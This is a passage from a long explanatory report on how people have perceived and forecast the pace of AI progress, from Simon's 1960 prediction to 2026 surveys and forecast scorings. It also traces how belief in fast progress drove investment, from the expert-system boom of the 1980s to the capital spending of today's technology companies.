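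A co-author of the institute's report replied that respondents had to choose the scenario that best matched their view, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already happened. The institute did accept the second criticism. In December 2025 it corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, not that there is a 23 percent chance of that scenario. The later questions on time horizons and general intelligence do not have this problem.

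### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions (NDTV, *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*). Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75 percent of their own work by 2030, while American workers expected 28 percent.

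Anthropic employees and the public agreed much more about what AI could already do than about how fast it would improve. About a quarter of each group thought current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a skilled professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten employees thought it could do so by 2027, against 38 percent of the public. Depending on the task, between 19 and 40 percent of the public said AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2 percent of employees.

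Employees see new models every day, so they may know more about how fast AI is improving. But their company's value depends on high expectations, and people who expect fast progress are more likely to apply there. Outside the company, people who use AI more also expect more of it. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56 percent expected it to manage at least seven of the study's eight test tasks by 2030, compared with 28 percent of people who had never used it and 96 percent of staff. Using AI may raise people's expectations, or people who already have high expectations may use it more.

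The method makes the public look slightly more confident than it was. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, reports that 12 to 21 percent of people answered "don't know", depending on the question, and that the researchers left those answers out. If they had counted everyone, the 39 percent would have been about 31 to 34 percent. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. The American sample also came from an online panel that people join by choice, which misses those who don't use the internet. When the polling company repeated the survey in September, the Nobel figure had risen to 44 percent.

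Even the public's answers imply a very fast pace. The researchers put each person's answers into an economic model to calculate how fast the American economy would be growing in 2030. The median was 17.1 percent a year for staff and 5.4 percent for the public. Growth of 5.4 percent would be exceptional for a rich country.

### Public polls on the pace of AI

Independent polls include people with no stake in an AI company, but they ask about pace in different ways. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults in March. Fifty-one percent said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38 percent about as fast, and 8 percent not as fast. Answers hardly differed by education. Between 49 and 54 percent of every generation said "faster", except among people born before 1946, of whom 42 percent said "faster" and 14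 percent had no opinion.

Other pollsters asked whether the pace was too fast. In September 2026, the research centre AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults from a randomly chosen panel. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 percent too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). An earlier Economist/YouGov poll found 71 percent for "too fast", according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. In January, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported 60 percent among registered voters, but the question was about the use of AI, not its development.

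When people say AI is moving "too fast", they are expressing what they want as well as what they see. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. On Quinnipiac's question about expectations, the gap was only 7 points, at 58 and 51 percent. Supporters of the two parties seem to have noticed much the same speed but disagreed about whether to welcome it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down. Very few wanted to stop it, largely because they thought the country had to keep ahead of China and hoped for medical breakthroughs.

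## Forecasts: what people predicted from the pace they saw

Forecasters who use their impression of the pace of AI to predict a date have to decide which years count as the trend, whether the pace will stay constant or keep rising, and whether to allow for sudden jumps. People with much the same facts have predicted dates centuries apart, partly because they made these decisions differently.

### Which years count as the trend

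Training compute has the longest record, so it is a good example of how much a forecast depends on its starting year. Suppose someone at the end of 2026 predicts when training runs will be a thousand times larger by assuming that the average growth since some earlier year will continue. If the rate that Sevilla and colleagues found for the years after 2010 held until the end of 2026, the average doubling time since 1956 is 12.9 months, more than twice as long as the average since 2012.

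The last column of the table applies Hanson's fractional-progress extrapolation from each starting year. It uses invented shares, which assume that AI had covered 10 percent of the way from its 1956 state by 1990, 20 percent by 2012, 30 percent by 2019 and 60 percent by the end of 2026.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time of training compute, in months | Years until it has grown a thousandfold | Years until human-level AI, with invented shares |
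|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 47 |
| 1990 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 30 |
| 2012 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 15 |
| 2019 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 11 |

The compute figure for 2019 is Epoch AI's rate for the largest language models since 2020.

All four rows assume a constant pace. With the invented shares, AI covered about 1.4 percentage points a year between 2012 and 2019 and 3.75 a year after that. If the pace rose by the same factor again, the remaining 40 percent would take about four years instead of eleven.

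A later starting year can make a forecast worse, because a recent burst may be about to end. At the beginning of 2010, the choice of starting year would have made little difference. The pace had hardly changed until then, so a forecast from any starting year would have given nearly 18 years for a thousandfold increase in training compute. At the rate that followed, the increase took less than five years.

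AI forecasters faced this choice in early 2025. METR's time horizon was then about an hour, and the average pace since 2019 implied about seven hours by November 2026. METR measured up to 27 hours, though on different tasks. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace since 2024 would last. He often forecast a pace about halfway between the faster trend and the older one, and most of these forecasts were too slow. He also misread steady exponential growth. On such a curve, if a benchmark score rises from 2 to 4 percent, it should later rise from 10 to 20 percent in the same amount of time, not from 10 to 12.

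Some scores rose too abruptly for forecasts based on past progress to work, whatever starting year they used. On ARC-AGI, a test made of small visual puzzles, scores rose only from 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024. Many people therefore expected meaningful progress to take years, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent.

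Extrapolating right after a jump in progress is also risky. The 68 problems left on djbinder's list of famous mathematical problems would take more than 70 years to solve at the average rate from 1992 to 2025, but about 13 months at the rate of the most recent six months. The longer estimate leaves out what AI can now do, and the shorter one assumes that the remaining problems are no harder than those AI has already solved.

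### Simon's 25 years

In 1960, four years after the field got its name, Herbert Simon made his best-known forecast, that machines would be technically capable of replacing "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years". Haigh, who quotes this in Communications of the ACM, adds that Simon expected machines to match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information within a decade. Simon had almost no trend to extrapolate, only a handful of programs, including a theorem prover he had built with Allen Newell and Clifford Shaw.

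When the deadline passed in 1985, expert systems were still confined to narrow jobs. Slow adoption does not excuse the forecast, because Simon predicted what machines would be able to do, not what organisations would use them for. Sixty-six years after the forecast, OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that take its researchers two to four hours, so Simon's timescale was too short by a factor of at least 2.6.

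He was more accurate about the order in which machines would learn different kinds of work. He expected them to replace professionals first, leaving a larger share of workers as "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant). So far AI has advanced further in mathematics and programming than in most physical work.

Haigh points out that overly optimistic forecasts about other parts of computing in the same era, such as graphics and databases, were eventually met and surpassed. Simon's mistake therefore went beyond expecting too much of computers, because he assumed that the methods that had proved theorems would extend to everything else people do with their minds.

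Simon was also less typical of his field than how often he is quoted suggests. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll that Donald Michie, the head of the Edinburgh laboratory, took in about 1972. Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to machine intelligence how long it would take computers to reach adult human level. One percent said ten years, 17 percent said 20, 19 percent said 50 and 25 percent said more than 50. These figures total only 62 percent, and Michie did not explain why in his very brief account. The most common of these answers put human-level AI after 2022, which was correct.

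### Sceptics and Shane Legg around 2010

In 2006 researchers returned to Dartmouth College, where the field got its name, for a fiftieth-anniversary conference. The organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 percent said more than 50 years and another 41 percent said never. Only 7 percent expected it within 25 years. Müller and Bostrom obtained these unpublished results from the organisers.

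Müller and Bostrom's own poll of 2012 and 2013 gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. They asked four groups, and 170 of 549 people replied. The 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI authors gave a median of 2050. Expert opinion had not necessarily changed so much in six years, because Müller and Bostrom's definition required machines only to do most professions as well as a typical human, which is much easier than simulating every aspect of intelligence. The sample may matter too, since 72 of the 170 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label used mostly by people who want to build human-level AI directly.

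Shane Legg was among the few who expected human-level AI by the late 2020s. In December 2009, shortly before he co-founded DeepMind, he wrote in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, that for the past ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he worked out his beliefs as a probability distribution, the most likely year was still 2025, the average was 2028, and he was 90 percent confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036.

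He started from a chart of the fastest computers of the previous 50 years. Their speed had grown exponentially, although people had told him in 1990, and again in 2000, that this could not continue for another decade. He projected 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, and concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back. The remaining question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He relied on neuroscience, which had found that the brain learns from rewards in much the same way as some computer programs. He admitted that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was a much harder problem, but guessed that machine learning would produce something to fill its role within ten years, without much help from neuroscientists.

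Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of AI, objected in the comments to the 90 percent range. He argued that if equally clever and well-informed people disagreed with Legg, Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong to be so confident. He named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT as an expert in both AI and the brain who strongly disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He conceded that his sample probably had a selection bias.

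Some of the steps can already be checked. In 2022, Frontier became the first officially ranked computer to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second, two years later than Legg projected. His guess about algorithms was broadly right, since GPT-3 was a powerful learned model of language by 2020, although it did not use the methods he had listed. He was also right that reinforcement learning would matter, though he recalled many people telling him it had nothing to do with AGI.

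The year Shane Legg thought most likely for AGI has passed, and in September 2026 he called it premature to say that anyone had achieved it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He was still comfortable with a 50 percent chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028. On 25 November he put the chance before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

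Legg's predicted year has barely changed since 2009, but he has defined the target more precisely. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reported in December 2025 that he meant an artificial agent able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years later. If "roughly human level" in 2009 meant minimal AGI, his forecast is still on course. If it meant full AGI, he has moved the date to the early or mid-2030s, which is still within his original range.

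What a forecaster measures can matter more than the year the record starts. Legg used a long record of computing power, which had grown steadily throughout the lull, and predicted an early date for human-level AI. Only a few years later, the respondents to Hanson's survey judged how far programs had advanced over twenty years, and their answers implied that human-level AI was centuries away.

### The 2016 milestones

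AI Impacts' 2016 survey is easier to score because 352 machine-learning researchers made forecasts for 32 specific tasks as well as for human-level AI. For each task, they gave the years by which they thought it had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible.

Levermore (2023) judged that by February 2023 AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, and that the researchers had expected about nine. He then calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

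Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and the researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times sooner. Levermore concluded that they had forecast fairly well.

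That describes their sense of the overall pace better than their knowledge of particular tasks. Someone who gave every milestone a 28 percent chance, which also adds up to nine, would have scored 0.22. Levermore did find that shuffling the forecasts among the tasks made the score much worse, at 0.31, but he tried only one random shuffle. He also rounded the researchers' probabilities down, which made their score slightly worse.

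The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged the same forecasts similarly. He counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". For example, the researchers had predicted that AI would write high-school history essays in 2023, and Alexander judged that it began to do so that year. His table seems to contain eight late or overdue milestones, however, so the researchers may have been slightly too optimistic.

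Whether a milestone counts as met depends on how it is defined. The survey called a task feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore used a stricter test, counting only what AI had publicly done, and did not count the essay milestone as met, though Alexander did. In *atari early*, Katja Grace judged that a milestone about Atari video games was probably already feasible, ahead of the researchers' forecast of a 10 percent chance by 2021. Levermore later marked it as unmet. When he changed his mind about two other milestones, the forecasts' Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21, according to the edit note on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*.

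The wording of the question matters even more. Asked when AI would have a 50 percent chance of writing a top-forty song, the researchers gave a median of ten years. Asked how likely this was within ten years, they said 27.5 percent. If AI managed it in that time, the squared error would be 0.25 for the 50 percent forecast and 0.53 for the 27.5 percent forecast. If it did not, the errors would be 0.25 and 0.08. The same respondents can therefore look cautious or rash, depending on which question the scorer picks. Levermore compared the two wordings for ten milestones and found that asking for a probability gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

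AI Impacts repeated the questions in summer 2022, and this time the forecasts were much too slow. Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and none that came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of coming so early. One was winning at poker, which the respondents expected in 2027 although AI had done it in 2019. Trick questions can't explain all of these errors, because ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that the respondents had placed four to ten years away.

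Alexander suspects that respondents in both years chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem rather than calculating dates. Between 2016 and 2022 the median forecast date moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and always naming the same number of years ahead. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts did well partly by luck, because about six years happened to be correct for many tasks.

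By late 2026 the 2016 forecasts looked less accurate than they had in 2023. The researchers had given AI a 10 percent chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals by 2026, and a 50 percent chance by 2066. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 met that milestone about forty years before the median date.

### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

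Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd's figure for July was already $100 billion. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80 percent success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. They also expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7 percent.

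Todd had been more optimistic than most, but his forecasts had mixed results. He had predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, and models reached 53 percent a year before that. His other three formal forecasts were still within his ranges, although he thought his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for AI companies by the end of 2026 might prove too high.

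AI experts' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI solved one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7 percent. But some experts were less sceptical, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey a quarter of experts gave an 81 percent chance by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 percent.

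Todd's verdict on company leaders is the least exact, because he gives no table of their forecasts. He says that someone who had expected their six-month predictions to come true within six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That range allows an error of up to a factor of three, as large as Simon's so far. But a company can plan around a delay of a year, whereas Simon's forecast is already more than four decades overdue.

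The other groups' misses are less independent than their number suggests. Mathematics, programming and time horizons all sped up at about the same time, so a forecaster who expected the older trend to return would have missed on all of them for the same reason. Eighteen months is also a short period, and progress was unusually fast throughout it. Todd is one author judging forecasts on a subject he writes about for a living, and in March 2025 he had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. However, he published his own misses, and other evidence suggests that such errors began before the 18 months he reviewed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that in 2021 forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, and that many thought a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva scored 50 percent that month.

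Most of Todd's questions concern benchmarks and revenue, which were changing quickly. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect by now on GDP or employment, which change more slowly. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, likewise credits people in the industry with predicting how fast AI would improve, but not yet with predicting that it would transform the world.

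Geoffrey Hinton, whose team built AlexNet, made the opposite mistake to Todd's forecasters. In 2016 he predicted that within about five years computers would read medical scans better than radiologists and the profession would disappear. Radiologists are still at work, and their numbers are expected to grow. Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake in a 2026 interview, quoted at length in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), which argues against regulation. Faster and cheaper reading of scans had led hospitals to do more of them, and he had based his picture of the whole profession on one former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. He mostly misjudged the job, so his mistake is weak evidence of how fast the software improved.

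### Mood and past failure as guides

Some people conclude from this record that forecasters extrapolate the mood of their decade. The 1960 and 2006 forecasts fit that conclusion well, as do some recent changes of mind. The median date in Grace and colleagues' surveys moved thirteen years earlier after ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he said 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Tom's Guide also reported that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments take the subject seriously.

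Forecasts have not always moved closer when AI seemed to be advancing quickly. The 2016 survey came four years into the deep-learning boom, yet its date for high-level machine intelligence was later than those in earlier surveys, which had ranged from 2035 to 2050. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* attributes part of the difference to a stricter definition. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for an early form of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose again, and then dropped sharply in April 2022, when Google published a larger language model. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed the public mood far more but hardly moved the forecast. The Metaculus forecasters were reacting to research papers, though Alexander thinks they overreacted to GPT-3 and then reversed most of the change for no good reason.

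A rival explanation is that people always put AGI about the same distance away, whatever the mood. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a finding that forecasters tend to say 15 to 25 years whenever they are asked, but warns that the data are limited. A 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made a similar claim, but its dataset contained an error, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*. The distance also varied in the larger surveys, where the median forecast was about 27 years away in 2012 and 2013, 45 in 2016 and 24 in 2023, although the definitions changed between the 2012–13 and 2016 surveys.

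People who give a date for human-level AI often have no worked-out model behind it, so a change in the date may reflect a striking event more than new information about the pace of progress. Having a model only partly solves this problem. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when somebody could afford it. Her median date for AI that can do everything people can was 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her more than she expected and partly because she had overestimated the cost of computing.

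Early optimists were wrong for decades, but their record counts against some of today's optimistic forecasts more than others. Simon's failure is good evidence against forecasts that leap from a few impressive programs to everything people can do. It is weaker evidence against forecasts that extend a measured trend by a year or two, which have recently erred mostly by underestimating progress. Sceptics have also been wrong. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would solve the kind of problems that OpenAI solved fourteen months later, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", as Todd recalls. In June 2026 Marcus predicted in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that AGI would not arrive this decade, arguing that today's systems lack physical skill and cannot produce new theories or new styles of art. The mathematical results do not refute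 that argument.

Legg's forecast looks impressive in 2026 partly because people remember the forecasts that are doing well. AI Impacts (2018) describes a survey of 60 participants at a 2011 AGI conference, nearly half of whom expected AGI before 2030. If it does arrive by then, they and Legg will all have been right, including any who based their forecasts only on enthusiasm for their field.

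## Investment: how belief in fast or slow progress moved money

In the early 1980s, governments and companies spent heavily on expert systems because they expected AI to advance quickly. When the systems disappointed them, many avoided anything called AI for years. Investors returned after 2012 and have since spent far more than anyone did in the 1980s.

### Expert systems for sale

An expert system keeps its rules separate from the inference engine, the program that applies them. Knowledge engineers interviewed an expert, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the expert whenever the system got a case wrong. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics, had a meningitis rule that made it suspect one particular bacterium if the infection might be bacterial, the laboratory had seen no organisms in the sample and the patient had serious burns.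 MYCIN's creators could remove the medical rules and leave an empty "shell" for others to fill with their own rules. Many start-ups sold shells like this.

The best-known commercial system was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into sets of compatible parts. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that almost every textbook or magazine article on expert systems repeated the story of how XCON had cut delivery times by months.

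Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, traced the companies that followed, using press reports and more than twenty interviews. By 1986 the four best-known sellers of expert-system shells, Carnegie Group, IntelliCorp, Teknowledge and Inference, had raised $72 million between them. Expert system sales were $74 million in 1985, and a 1986 forecast put them at $800 million in 1990, which implied growth of about 60 percent a year. Forecasts for the whole AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Actual revenue was around $400 million, so these forecasts were five to thirty times too high. Phillips warns that even reputable magazines gave very different figures for the industry's size, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

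Some buyers of expert systems were not optimistic about them. In a 1986 study for the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand, most financial executives were "less than enthusiastic" about the technology, but many thought staying out was too risky.

### Japan's plan and DARPA's billion dollars

Japan's government, companies and universities began the Fifth Generation project in 1981, aiming to make AI a reality by 1992. Edward Feigenbaum, whose Stanford group had built MYCIN, led a campaign to present the project as a threat to the American economy. He warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested massively in expert systems. He had co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, so he stood to gain from the spending he called for.

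The campaign worked. Britain started its Alvey program, Europe started ESPRIT, and American companies formed a research consortium that paid for Lenat's Cyc project. The fear of Japan turned out to be unfounded. When the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, the New York Times called it Japan's "Lost Generation". The excerpt of the article that Watkins reproduces mentions one benefit, which was that hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers had learned advanced computer science.

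The largest American response was DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes what the program promised the armed forces: an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, did not want to promise specific applications because he thought research was too uncertain. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, seems to have known this too, but he was willing to name applications, and he sold the program to Washington. Because the program won its funding by promising specific products, any failure to deliver them would be easy to see.

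*ARPA and SCI*, a long review of Roland and Shiman's history of the program, quotes its technical targets. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second. Faster chips would make this speed possible, and the expert systems would control the vehicles and other applications, so a failure at one level would affect everything above it.

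### Computers built for one language

Most AI programs were written in Lisp, a programming language that ran slowly on ordinary computers. In the 1970s researchers at MIT built a computer designed for it. In 1980 people from their laboratory founded two companies, Lisp Machines Inc. and Symbolics, to sell such machines. Lisp Machines Inc.'s first models cost about $100,000 each. By 1986 the market had reached $200 million, and Symbolics had 58 percent of it.

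Ordinary computers then caught up, because makers of general-purpose chips sold to a much larger market and could spend more on improving their products. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Phillips found that some customers had bought the machines because of publicity about AI and did not know what to do with them. By 1987 nearly everyone who wanted one already had one. Lisp Machines filed for bankruptcy that April. Symbolics had signed ten-year office leases in 1986 because it expected to grow, then had trouble finding tenants for the space it didn't need. It filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

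### What failed and what lasted

Expert systems gave unreliable answers on cases near the edge of what their rules covered. Senator adds that they had no common sense, could not learn and handled uncertain information badly. When products or procedures changed, people had to rewrite the rules, so companies that had bought software to replace experts had to hire other experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total would have been about $6 million. That was well below the savings DEC reported, but few companies saved as much as DEC.

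The systems also did not scale. Writing MYCIN's 475 rules had taken 20 person-years, and at that pace the 30,000 rules DARPA wanted would have taken about 1,260. DARPA hoped that better shells from IntelliCorp and Teknowledge would speed up rule-writing, but four years into the program its managers were preparing to end both contracts. Faster computers did arrive, but *ARPA and SCI* argues that they made no difference because expert systems had no way to use the extra power.

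Other problems had little to do with intelligence. Customers kept their data in software written in other languages, and connecting it to a Lisp program took scarce, expensive programmers. Start-ups sold empty shells to companies that wanted finished products. Phillips concludes that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s went into regular use. Haigh compares them with relational databases, which store records in linked tables. Relational databases also began as disputed academic ideas that start-ups brought to market, but they grew into a large industry. So investors in the 1980s were willing to fund a new kind of software when customers could use it.

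Rule-based systems remained useful on a smaller scale. Oracle and other database makers built rule processing into their products. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) cites a 1997 review that counted more than 12,000 separate expert systems in use and valued the North American market at about $250 million. That was more than three times the 1985 sales figure but less than a third of the forecast for 1990.

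Strategic Computing also produced DART, a program that planned the movement of supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman write that it saved the Defense Department more than the whole initiative had cost. *ARPA and SCI* points out that such a saving could also show how wasteful the earlier planning had been. The self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University were slow, and small changes in the road confused them, but they were ancestors of the cars in the desert races of 2004 and 2005.

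### How the money disappeared

Some researchers foresaw the collapse. At a 1984 conference panel recorded in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Roger Schank of Yale described how it might happen. He said large companies were setting up AI groups, often with people who had done little more than read a book on the subject. When these groups produced less than expected, the companies' presidents would complain to senior defense officials, and the government would lose interest. Ron Ohlander of DARPA disagreed because he thought government funding was hard to start but likely to continue once it had started.

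Schank was closer to right about the outcome. In 1987 DARPA's new head of computing research, Jack Schwartz, cut AI funding sharply, and at the end of that year DARPA abandoned its main effort to build a self-driving land vehicle. It moved its computing money towards powerful machines for scientific calculation. But the published accounts attribute the cuts to poor results, Schwartz's judgement that AI was not the next big wave, and tighter budgets overall, and don't mention complaints from company presidents.

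The cuts hurt companies as well as laboratories, because the government had been a major customer of the start-ups. The February 1988 issue of a trade newsletter, summarised in *Spang Robinson Report, V4 N2*, reported that the insurer Equitable Life had disbanded its whole research group, including AI, and that many AI programmers from financial firms were looking for work. The National Library of Medicine was still recruiting AI programmers, so the slump had not yet reached every part of government.

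Start-up money then became scarce. Phillips writes that most financiers avoided "artificial intelligence" companies in the early 1990s, when research grants were also hard to get.

### The return of money after 2012

After AlexNet's success, technology companies replaced governments as the main source of money. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google, Facebook and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on acquisitions and research teams. They could add neural networks to products that already had very large numbers of users. But size did not guarantee a return. According to Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, IBM lost billions trying to build a health-care business on Watson, its quiz-winning program, and Amazon lost tens of billions on devices for its voice assistant, Alexa.

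OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That was over 2,000 times the cost of training GPT-2 four years earlier. Companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024, according to Stanford figures that Senator quotes. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*.

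Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total, up to $740 billion, was about 80 percent more than in 2025. Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

Commitments for later years are even larger. The four and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion by late October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in.

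On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The price rose 17 percent that day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. Within a week the shares had fallen below the offer price, but by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it, which added more than $600 billion to the company's value. The outlook for AI probably did not change that much in so short a time.

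OpenAI's annualised revenue, its recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*. The $70 billion figure that circulated in September counted sales through partners in full, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Anthropic also counts them in full, so its figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's $50 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned.

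### The feedback between belief and progress

If money speeds up research, beliefs about the pace of AI can partly make themselves true:

1. People believe that AI is advancing quickly, so companies and governments put more money into it.
2. The money buys computing power and pays researchers.
3. More computing power and more researchers produce better systems.
4. The better systems confirm the belief, and more money follows.

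In the 1980s the second and third steps largely failed. A DARPA official told Schank that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on. Companies were also hiring people away to develop products. The faster computers did not produce better expert systems. The fourth step still continued for a while because journalists kept citing early successes such as XCON.

Since 2012 the second and third steps have worked much better. A company with money can buy more chips right away, while training more researchers takes years. Neural networks have also kept improving as they are made larger, though with diminishing returns.

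The loop grows or fades depending on how strongly each step responds to the one before. Suppose 10 percent more money makes progress 3 percent faster. If investors respond by adding another 12 percent, each round is larger than the last. If they add only 6 percent, the rounds shrink from 10 percent to 6 to 3.6 and so on, for a total increase of about 25 percent. With the same weaker response, an initial cut of 10 percent grows to about 25 percent.

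The same loop in reverse could explain the 1990s. Expert systems disappointed, grants and start-up money became scarce, and universities could support fewer young researchers. Fewer researchers produced fewer striking results, which seemed to confirm that AI was not progressing. Researchers had also stopped calling much of their work AI, so some of their results could not change anyone's mind about the field.

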